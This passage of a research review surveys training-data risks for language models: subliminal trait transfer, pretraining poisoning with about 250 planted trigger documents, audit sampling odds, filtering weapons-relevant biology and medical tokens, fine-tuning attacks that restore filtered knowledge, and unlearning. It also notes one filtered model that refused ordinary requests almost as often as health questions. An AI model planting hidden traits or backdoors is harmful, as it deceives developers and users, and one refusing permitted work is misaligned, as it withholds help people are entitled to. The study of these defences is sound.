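Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained student models on 10,000 lists of numbers. Traits passed from teacher to student best at middling LoRA ranks, weakly at very low or high ones, and not at all with full fine-tuning. The wording around the data also mattered. In one setting, the student of a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the standing instructions used in training, but in 12.9% without them, not much above the original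 model's 8.9%. The team concluded that the effect is fragile and an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) proposed that an instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that fine-tuning installs a similar vector in the student. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. When the team cancelled the vector inside the teacher while it wrote the numbers used to train students, the students acquired almost none of the preference. For some animals, including giraffes, the vector could not change the original model's answers, and students did not acquire a love of those animals either.

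Under this account, the starting model matters because a vector that makes a model talk about cats also changes the numbers it writes, and those changes differ from one model to another. Like Nief and colleagues, the team found no transfer under full fine-tuning in any of three models.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When the learning rate was tuned for each rank, the lowest ranks transmitted the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

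With 500,000 different lists, however, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of lists many times did not have the same effect. For each setting, Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate that gave the most transfer without making the student incoherent, so their figures show what can happen rather than what a typical developer should expect. They still show that the effect does not require LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also reports some transfer of a preference for cats under full fine-tuning.

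A shared starting model has turned out to be less necessary than it first appeared. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small base models, mostly of 160 million parameters, and compared each student with control students whose teachers had no preference. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any control, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their pretraining data in a different order, 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Some transfer also occurred between different architectures. The strongest results between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language.

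These findings are fairly reassuring about pretraining. A model begins pretraining with random weights, so it normally shares no starting point with the models that wrote part of its corpus, and hidden traits should transfer only weakly. The risk is greater in post-training, because developers often fine-tune a model on text from another model built on the same base. But none of these experiments involved pretraining a large model on a teacher's text, and Feng and colleagues' results show that more data can reveal an effect that smaller tests miss.

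### Whether abilities can pass too

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether a model can pass on an ability through unrelated text, as it can a simple trait such as a love of owls. They trained a Qwen model (the teacher) to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer unrelated instructions. After removing prompts and answers that mentioned counting or spelling, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model (the student) on the remaining 11,000 examples. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. When the team fine-tuned only the attention layers of both teacher and student, which relate tokens to one another, the student reached 59.8% and the teacher 95.2%.

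The original model could already count letters a little, so the team tested an entirely new ability by training a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the correct answers, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. A student trained only on the teacher's text learned just the format of the answers.

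That difference matters for corpora, which contain text but no probabilities. One conditional habit, answering in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, did pass to a student model through plain lists of numbers, but it took 4.5 million lists, and the student answered at most 17% of such prompts in French. Letter counting did not pass from Qwen to a Nemotron model. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and do not claim that such transfer is common in practice.

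The worry for a developer who filters out a forget domain is that a model that knows the domain could influence another model through answers on a harmless topic, such as cookery. These experiments make that conceivable for skills, but they did not test whether a body of facts, such as the steps of a laboratory procedure, can be passed on this way. The failure with plain text suggests that new and complicated knowledge would be hard to transmit.

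### Looking at content and asking about origin

A rule about origin depends on establishing who wrote a text, whereas a content filter has to recognise something in the text itself. An origin rule can therefore exclude number sequences generated by a teacher model even if nobody knows what traits they could pass on to a student. The Common Pile's ban on model-written text is a rule of this kind, while MixtureVitae has no such ban. A date rule with an early cutoff is the most dependable way to exclude model-written text, because no language model wrote anything before 1931. The talkie model uses such a cutoff for its pretraining data, but its post-training used modern models.

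Rules about origin are weakest on recent web pages, where authors seldom say whether a model helped them, so developers would like to detect hidden influence directly. One approach, data attribution, uses the gradients from training to estimate how much each example contributed to a given behaviour. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on three models. In one Qwen model, training on the 30% of examples that the best method ranked highest produced the full preference for dogs. The same method did worse for elephants, and in an OLMo model the ranking of whole examples was close to useless except for dogs. Masking individual tokens worked better than dropping whole examples. All three methods require the developer to name the behaviour in advance, which is a serious drawback when the trait is unknown.

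*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method called SALVE that uses training data to recover prompts describing the data's hidden trait. It succeeded even on data that affects models other than the one used to prepare it, so hidden traits can sometimes be detected. Feng and colleagues cite similar evidence about a related effect, called phantom transfer, in which ordinary written answers pass a preference from one model to an unrelated one. People and language models can often spot subtle traces of the preference, which researchers first thought was invisible.

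SALVE's cross-model test is also a problem for rules about origin. A model with a hidden instruction chose examples from an existing collection of paired answers, and training on those examples gave the trait to other models. A record of who wrote each document would miss this, because the influence comes from the model that selected the documents. Corpus builders routinely use models to filter text, but the evidence so far comes from post-training on preferences, and it is unclear whether a biased filter could shape a pretraining corpus in the same way.

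### Planted documents

Hidden traits can spread by accident, but some people may publish text to change the models that learn from it. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of a corpus, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions challenged the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed at every size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, even though the largest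 models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

Gibberish is a nuisance and easy to measure, which is partly why the team chose it. In its summary of the study, Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier researchers found it harder to plant behaviour such as bypassing safeguards. In a related experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour.

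*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to planted text depends on its size and on how far training has progressed, so the number of documents needed to poison a model may be less constant than the first results suggested. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that planted public discussions favouring one entity over another shifted the preferences of base models, but that instruction fine-tuning removed much of the shift. About 40% of it remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion.

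An open licence gives no protection against planted text, because the person who writes the text owns the copyright and can license it to everyone. Anything a contributor writes for Wikipedia comes under the site's open licence, so it passes the licence test without anyone misstating its licence. The Independent reported that Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks, who co-wrote the study, gave Wikipedia as an example of a source where planting 250 articles would be relatively easy. However, Wikipedia's volunteers remove a great deal of bad text, so a planted article may not last until a developer copies the site.

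How exposed a corpus is to planted text depends on who can add to its sources. Outsiders can't easily insert a judgment into a court's records, so KL3M, which leaves out Wikipedia because of its licence, is probably harder to attack than the Common Pile. Old print is safer still because nobody can now add an article to a newspaper from 1925, though a developer has to trust whoever supplied the scan.

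### Searching an open corpus

When developers publish a corpus, outsiders can search it to establish whether it contains a particular sentence. They can also use searches to correct a developer's account of the corpus, as happened with the central bank minutes in OLMo-2's corpus. A search is much weaker evidence that something is absent, because the searcher has to know what to look for.

Reading a random sample is unlikely to find a few hundred documents. If an auditor reads n documents from a corpus of N, of which k are planted, the chance of seeing at least one planted document is

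**P = 1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ**

The largest models in Souly and colleagues' study trained on 260 billion tokens, and the planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If every document had that length, the corpus would contain about 155 million documents. An auditor who read 10,000 of them would have a 1.6% chance of seeing one of the 250 planted documents. For an even chance, the auditor would have to read about 430,000. The auditor would also have to recognise the planted text, which is easy if it is gibberish but much harder if it is a plausible opinion.

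Outsiders also have to trust that the published files are the ones the developer used. Even honest records can be wrong. Tang and colleagues wanted to use a suite of published research models that supposedly had different starting weights. The suite had unusually open documentation, but they discovered that the starting weights were the same and had to retrain two models themselves.

### Certificates and public summaries

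A developer that won't publish its corpus can ask a third party to vouch for it. The non-profit Fairly Trained certifies models whose developers have permission to use their training data. Ed Newton-Rex, a former Stability AI executive, launched it in January 2024. The data must be in the public domain, under a suitable open licence, licensed by contract or owned by the developer. In March 2024, KL3M became the first language model to receive the certificate.

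Applicants for Fairly Trained's certificate describe their data and their checks on rights in a written submission. The certificate therefore shows that an outside organisation has examined the developer's account and found that it meets a published standard. Fairly Trained has to trust that the account is complete, because it does not repeat the training or read the corpus. The certificate also concerns permission to use the data, so a model could qualify after training on openly licensed virology papers or on a planted article.

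The European Union relies on disclosure. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main datasets, the kinds of data the company bought or collected from users, and any use of model-written text. For scraped text, most companies must list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken.

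Such a summary can reveal that a company scraped a particular newspaper's site, which helps the newspaper assert its rights. It can't show whether the corpus included a particular article, and smaller domains may not appear. The template gives the amount of text only in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. German Commons and Common Corpus would both fall into that band, although Common Corpus is about 13 times as large.

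The Commission's AI Office monitors whether companies meet the duty, but the Act does not require it to check the training data work by work. The public therefore depends on the company's honesty and record-keeping. The summary is at least a statement on record for which the company is legally responsible, and a journalist or former employee could later contradict it.

### Proving which data produced a model

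None of these methods shows that a model's weights came from a particular set of files. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a "proof of training data", a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that certain data produced certain weights.

The developer gives the verifier the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier picks some segments of the training, reruns each from one saved copy, and checks that the result is close to the next. The match is only approximate because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. The developer must also commit in advance to the random numbers that determine the data order, which makes it harder to choose a convenient order afterwards.

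A second check relies on a model predicting a passage unusually well for a while after training on it. If the developer says it trained on a document during a certain stretch of training, the model's prediction error on that document should fall there. The verifier can test this without repeating the training. In experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every attack then known from earlier research on proofs of training.

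Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a certificate or a summary, but the verifier needs access to data and weights that most companies keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, could in principle let a developer prove a statement about the data without revealing the data, but early demonstrations used networks far smaller than today's language models. Verifiers also have to work with samples, because repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original.

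Small additions are the hardest to catch. If extra text affected only one stretch of training and the verifier reran a random 1% of stretches, the check would miss it 99 times out of 100. A few hundred documents spread across the run might change each stretch by less than the differences the verifier has to tolerate between machines. Even a perfect proof would confirm only that the listed files produced the weights. The verifier would still have to find out who wrote the text in those files and who chose it.

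## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Licence and date rules keep dangerous text out of a corpus only by accident. A content rule targets such text directly, but somebody has to define what counts as dangerous, and software must then detect it in hundreds of millions of documents. Two detailed public studies have measured how well this works. O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents about biology relevant to weapons, and Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens about medicine.

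### A stand-in for dangerous biology

Researchers can't openly publish a test of how to make biological weapons, because the answers would be hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. The questions cover harmless knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge, in fields such as virology. The benchmark comes with 24,453 scientific papers that contain this related knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology, which gave the team labelled examples of what to remove and what to keep.

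One weakness of the test is that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, when guessing should score 25%. The team found and dropped 405 questions that three other language models could all answer from the options alone. It also made a second version of the test that presents each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options for clues. Software calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer and selects the most probable one.

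Both versions measure only factual knowledge. A person who wanted to build a weapon would also need help with planning and laboratory work, which multiple-choice questions hardly test.

### A word list followed by a classifier

The filter has two stages:

1. **Word list.** A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the labelled papers, and the team narrowed them down to 6,178. Software then searched every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, went straight into the corpus.
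2. **Classifier.** A small model called ModernBERT, which the team had fine-tuned for the task, read the remaining documents and gave each a score between 0 and 1 for unwanted knowledge. The team removed everything that scored above 0.0105. With such a low threshold, it removed many harmless documents in order to miss few harmful ones.

The labelled examples were all scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear in a lecture or an exam. The team therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lectures and exams, and added the results to the classifier's training data.

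Searching for words takes almost no computation, and the classifier had to process only about a twelfth of the documents. Building and running both stages added 0.83% to the computation of a training run, and rewriting the papers accounted for about half of that.

The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by a final stage of 50 billion tokens with more science and more questions and answers. The "strong" filter removed every document flagged by the word list alone, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage and 9.4% in the final one. The "weak" filter did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5.0%. Every model still trained on 550 billion tokens, so a shortage of text can't explain the differences between them.

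### What the filtered models knew

The table gives percentages of correct answers. LAMBADA, the only test not mentioned earlier, measures whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Filter | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
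| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. They still scored nine or ten points above chance when they could see the options, so filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models still use general tricks for multiple-choice tests, even on the questions left after cleaning. That is plausible, but the models may also retain some real knowledge.

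A further experiment supports the explanation that the filtered models did badly because they lacked the knowledge, rather than because they had seen fewer biology questions and did not know the format. The team trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing those that the word list flagged. Both gained about two points on WMDP-Bio, and the gap between them stayed the same.

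Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The weak filter also raised the LAMBADA score by seven points, but removing virology text should not make a model better at predicting the last word of a story passage, so some of these scores probably vary by several points for reasons unrelated to dangerous knowledge.

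Even the unfiltered model scored only 43% on the cleaned questions, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size but had far more training. The filter therefore had less knowledge to suppress than it would have in a leading model.

### Tampering with the filtered models

To imitate an attacker who has the weights, the team fine-tuned its models on the 24,453 papers labelled as unwanted in the benchmark. The test was demanding because the experts had drawn the exam questions from the same papers. Each attack consisted of two passes through the papers, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps, and took about 17 hours on two chips.

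O'Brien and colleagues call a model tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered model after the attack. The filtered models passed, though the attack raised their scores. This criterion is weaker than it may sound, because a model can meet it after relearning much of what the filter removed.

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. Models protected only by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's score after a little tampering, and lost their protection even when the team fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning did not restore the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology, so a user who adapts a filtered model for harmless work is unlikely to undo the filter by accident.

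Ten thousand steps is a lot by the standards of earlier tests but not much for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect that getting good data will be harder. WMDP's makers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and an attacker who wanted truly dangerous material might need rarer expertise. The protection therefore depends on how hard the removed documents are to find, and filtering out published papers does little to stop an attacker who can download them.

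The team also tried teaching the models false biology, rather than just leaving them ignorant of the subject. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the labelled papers with wrong facts, and the team mixed the results into the final stage of training. The models relearned the subject slightly more slowly in one version of the test, but their scores often went up. This may be because even false papers taught them the field's vocabulary, which helps with guessing.

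### Dangerous information in the prompt

The most serious limit of these models is that they could still use information from the prompt, as the test with research abstracts showed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the test's 1,000 questions, with instructions to make them hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models had never learned the facts being tested, but they knew enough general biology to understand the abstracts.

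Circuit breaking helped here because it interfered with the model's use of dangerous text, wherever the text came from. Models with both protections mostly failed the questions even when the text they were given contained the answer. But when the team first fine-tuned a model on the unwanted papers and then supplied the abstract, every defence failed.

O'Brien and colleagues' partial reply is that someone with a search engine could read the same pages without a model. This is reasonable if the model merely repeats a page, but less reassuring if it can find twenty papers, reconcile them and explain them to a beginner.

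The same property could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train a model without the sensitive material and connect it to a database of that material only when serving verified users, such as vaccine researchers.

### Why remove single tokens

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. A long article about farming may contain one sentence on a disease, and a medical paper contains many sentences about statistics. Rathi and Radford measured this mixing in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using medicine as the knowledge to remove. Only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens. A good document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine. A developer who discarded them would lose as much non-medical text as medical text and still leave scattered medical sentences in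 the rest of the corpus.

The two researchers chose medicine because they could afford to train only small models, which learn too little about weapons for a filter to make a measurable difference. Their definition of medicine covers symptoms, treatments, drugs, disease and human physiology, but not psychiatry, public health or childcare. They wanted to remove medical knowledge from the models but keep biology, much as a developer might want to remove knowledge of weapons but keep the related science.

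They tried two ways of filtering a token:

- **Loss masking** leaves the token in the text, but the model gets no training on predicting it. The model can still read the word "catheter" while it learns to predict the harmless words that follow.
- **Removal** also replaces the token with a marker that hides it. The model never sees the word, but the surrounding sentence becomes harder to follow.

Researchers compared models with 521 million parameters, varying the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50%. Filtering tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge.

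### How to label a token

Human labellers could not mark billions of tokens one by one, and a single word is often ambiguous. "Virus", for example, may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford started from a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had built for Google's Gemma 2 9B model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic.

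A language model wrote a description of each feature, and another picked out those about medicine. About 600 reliable ones remained. A token counted as medical if two or more of these features responded to it at least four standard deviations above their average. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, so that it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

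Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers labelled only a sample in this way. They used the sample to train a much smaller classifier, which reads the text in both directions for context. On web pages it had not seen, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that really are medical (precision) with the share of medical tokens that the classifier flags (recall), and a perfect classifier scores 1. The test labels came from the same imperfect labelling, so 0.89 measures agreement with those labels.

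### Compute slowdown and the 7,000-fold figure

The study's headline result is a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 for token removal. The calculation starts with a model's loss on medical articles, which measures how badly it predicts them. Let C_f be the compute that went into training the filtered model, and C_b the compute with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss. Then:

**slowdown = C_f / C_b**

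The paper's appendix prints this fraction the other way up, which would give 1/7,000, but the meaning is clear from the text. The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and with six operations per parameter and token, the figures come out roughly as follows:

- Training the filtered model: 6 × 1.8 billion × 36 billion = 3.9 × 10²⁰ operations
- Matching it without a filter: 3.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ 7,000 = 5.6 × 10¹⁶ operations
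- Model that this smaller budget pays for: about 22 million parameters, trained on 430 million tokens

The filtered model therefore predicted medical articles about as well as an unfiltered model one-eightieth its size. Document filtering gave about a 30-fold slowdown. By the same arithmetic, that corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters, which would still contain a fair amount of medical knowledge.

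The exact figure of a 7,000-fold slowdown is somewhat uncertain because it seems to require extending the trend below the smallest unfiltered model. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million parameters and would have used only about 900 times less compute than the largest. The large difference between token removal and document filtering doesn't depend on this extrapolation.

The slowdown also doesn't measure how much more compute an attacker would need, because an attacker would start from the filtered model, which already has good English and general knowledge, and fine-tune it on medical text. When Rathi and Radford tested this, bringing their largest models back to the unfiltered model's loss took 13 times as much fine-tuning text after token removal as after RMU, an unlearning method, and only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Document filtering's advantage over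 RMU is much smaller than the advantage O'Brien and colleagues found for it over circuit breaking, but the two studies used different subjects, defences and definitions of recovery.

Other tests confirm that the models lost medical knowledge as well as fluency. They scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged their answers to common health questions, and the paper gives the drop in correctness from token filtering as tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another. One model's answer attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Outside medicine, scores fell only in biology, and only slightly.

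### Larger models and later filtering

Filtering became more effective as the models grew. With more compute, an unfiltered model's loss on medical text falls steadily, while a filtered model's loss falls more slowly because little of its training text is about medicine. The gap between them therefore widens. This is encouraging for developers, because a method that worked on small models could have failed on large ones.

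Two things make it less encouraging. As models grew, filtering left them further behind unfiltered models of the same size, but restoring their medical knowledge took less fine-tuning relative to the compute spent on pretraining. The largest model also had only 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have. Rathi and Radford warn that the gap with unfiltered models could start to shrink if very capable models learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses. Mohri and colleagues found that large models can extract useful information from very noisy text, which makes this worry more concrete.

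Filtering was also about ten times less effective when the researchers started it 40% of the way through training instead of at the beginning. Later training on clean text evidently does not erase what a model learned earlier.

### Wrong labels

Labels for a dangerous subject will probably be less accurate than labels for medicine, so Rathi and Radford flipped a random share of their medical labels. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and further increases had progressively smaller effects.

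Developers can partly compensate for a poor classifier by setting a low threshold, so that it flags anything remotely suspicious. It will then remove nearly all of the unwanted text but only part of the harmless text, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. However, the model will perform worse on everything for a given amount of compute.

Labels can also be coarse. The researchers had Claude label whole sentences or documents and gave every token the label of the text around it. Token classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse than those trained on the detailed ones. A larger token classifier could also improve on labels from a weaker one, but document classifiers did not, so token filtering may be the better choice for subjects where good labels are scarce.

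### Training an ignorant model to refuse

A model that knows nothing about a subject may still try to answer questions on it, as the botulism example shows, although a developer would prefer it to refuse. Some researchers have argued that a model must know harmful material to recognise it, and experiments with toxic language support this view.

To test this for knowledge, Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. On new health questions, the model trained with tokens removed refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

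The researchers suggest that a model trained on data with tokens removed only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easy. Abusive language is different because it mostly uses words that also appear in the model's harmless training text.

They confirmed that, as the same explanation implies, their filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, since both were equally unfamiliar. A developer could train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse only those about infections.

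### What filter errors cost

A filter can remove harmless text (a false positive) or miss dangerous text (a false negative). Because dangerous text is rare, a filter with even a low false positive rate can remove far more harmless text than dangerous text.

Suppose a corpus has one trillion tokens, of which one billion, or 0.1%, are dangerous. A cautious filter removes 98% of the dangerous tokens but also 5% of the harmless ones. A selective filter removes 80% of the dangerous tokens and only 0.1% of the harmless ones.

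| | Cautious filter | Selective filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tokens removed | 980 million | 800 million |
| Dangerous tokens missed | 20 million | 200 million |
| Harmless tokens removed | 50 billion | 1 billion |
| Dangerous share of removed text | 2% | 44% |

The cautious filter leaves a tenth as much dangerous text but discards 50 times as much harmless text. It still misses 20 million dangerous tokens, and that number grows with the corpus. At the same rates, it would miss 300 million in a corpus of 15 trillion, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their tampering attack. A model would probably learn less from those tokens scattered through a huge corpus than from concentrated fine-tuning on them, but it might still learn something.

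False positives aren't spread evenly across subjects either. If a fifth of the 50 billion lost tokens came from 20 billion tokens of ordinary biology, the corpus would lose half of its ordinary biology even though the overall loss was only 5%. Scores on general benchmarks might barely change, but a biologist using the model would quickly notice the gap.

O'Brien and colleagues' word list worked much like the cautious filter. On a labelled test set, it flagged 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. Unwanted documents made up more than a third of that test set but are much rarer on the web, so the share of mistakes among the removed web pages was probably far higher.

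The classifier did not correct all of these mistakes. It rejected an article about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a page about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a question about how to make software harder to reverse-engineer. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their filters probably have high false-positive rates, but they conclude that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much, because removing almost a tenth of the training documents did little harm to the models' performance.

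That conclusion holds for general benchmarks and a small model. Filtering could do more harm to a company that sells a model to research laboratories, because its customers pay partly for the model's knowledge of science closely related to the filtered material.

### Working out what the filter removed

Even an error-free filter removes only text that contains the unwanted knowledge, and a model may still infer some of that knowledge from the remaining documents.

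*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarises an experiment by Treutlein and colleagues on such inferences. They fine-tuned models on examples that each gave some information about a concept, but not enough to identify it. The models still learned the concept and applied it in new tasks.

This ability may grow as models improve. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), researchers taught models facts about invented chatbots and then showed them examples of a chatbot's behaviour. GPT-4o could use the facts to infer which chatbot had produced the examples, though not for every behaviour. The smaller GPT-4o mini could not. If general capability explains the difference, a filter that works on a small model could leave a larger one with enough clues to infer what was removed.

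These experiments involved simple concepts and fictional facts. A laboratory procedure has many steps that depend on one another, and a model that inferred most of them correctly might still fail. The studies show that models can draw inferences from scattered evidence, but give little idea of how much dangerous science a model could reconstruct.

Filters also select text by topic, which is only a rough guide to what a model can learn from it. Rathi and Radford point out that some text improves a capability without containing any knowledge of the domain. A manual on debugging instruments might make a model better at laboratory work in general, including dangerous work, but a biosecurity classifier would be unlikely to flag it.

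Tools provide a more direct route, since a model with a search engine can look up the missing papers. The test with research abstracts suggests that it would understand many of them. Filtering may still help. Rathi and Radford argue that a model ignorant of a subject has to do much more of its reasoning about it in writing, which gives a company's monitoring software more to detect. This helps only while the company runs the model, because its software doesn't monitor copies that other people run on their own computers.

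### What AI companies say about their own filters

Among leading companies, Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. They pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of training examples.

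At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the advantage over guessing shrank by a third:

**(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33**

Tests of harmless abilities showed no significant loss. When the team filtered more aggressively, performance in harmless chemistry and biology fell most. Filtering reduced dangerous knowledge modestly, and the unfiltered model had little to begin with. The team did not test how easily fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

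The study also shows how hard it is to choose a filter in advance. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on artificial documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, but it was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so they tried using it to recheck documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data, although the filter was meant to lower that score. The artificial documents were probably too unlike real web pages to be a good test. The team settled on the cheaper classifier alone.

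Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A hospital and an anonymous stranger would get the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge. To get around this, the company has explored confining sensitive knowledge to a removable part of the weights. Rathi and Radford instead suggest training a filtered model for the public, then training a copy of it on the missing material for trusted users. This would cost far less than pretraining two models.

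OpenAI has said less about its filtering. In the model card for its open-weight model, quoted by Fortune (2025), the company said it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The card indicates that OpenAI reused an existing filter. Google's reports on its models also mention filtering. Rathi and Radford cite reports from Google, OpenAI and Meta as evidence that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering for safety.

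None of this lets outsiders judge how well the filters work. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the developers that had mentioned such filtering by August 2025 did not say precisely what or how much they removed, or how they measured success. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of that study, told Fortune that companies keep quiet because of competition and copyright concerns. Academic groups can do little to fill this gap because such experiments are expensive. The pretraining for *Deep Ignorance* alone used a computing contract worth $476,000.

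A company that says it filters "harmful content" may not be referring to weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses that phrase for its pretraining filter, but the details it gives concern duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material. It leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work.

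## Leaving knowledge out compared with removing it afterwards

Filtering works only if the developer knows what to exclude before training starts. Developers sometimes discover a danger or receive a deletion request after training has finished. Unlearning is meant for these cases because it is applied to a finished model. Researchers have compared it directly with filtering and developed several methods that fall between the two.

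### Exact and approximate unlearning

Interest in unlearning grew out of privacy law. If someone asks a company to delete their records, the company can erase the files, but a model trained on them may still reproduce what they contained. Exact unlearning produces the weights the company would have obtained by training from scratch without the records. The most direct way to do this is to repeat the whole training run without them. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes exact unlearning as impractical for large language models. Approximate unlearning accepts different weights as long as the model's outputs resemble those of the retrained model.

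Lee and colleagues use the term "oracle" for an ideal model retrained on the original corpus with everything directly related to the unwanted ability perfectly removed. Filtering the pretraining data is an attempt to build this oracle, and it falls short only because filters make mistakes. Approximate unlearning is meant to imitate the oracle with much less compute.

Safety researchers use the word "unlearning" more loosely than privacy researchers do. In a privacy case, the material to forget is a definite list of records from the training data. In a weapons case, the material is a sample of texts about the subject, which may never have been in the training data. The developer also wants the model to lose related knowledge that the sample doesn't mention. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) lists other uses of unlearning, including removing copyrighted content and particular words or phrases.

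### How an unlearning method works

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the finished model to reduce a loss with two parts:

**L = L_forget + α · L_retain**

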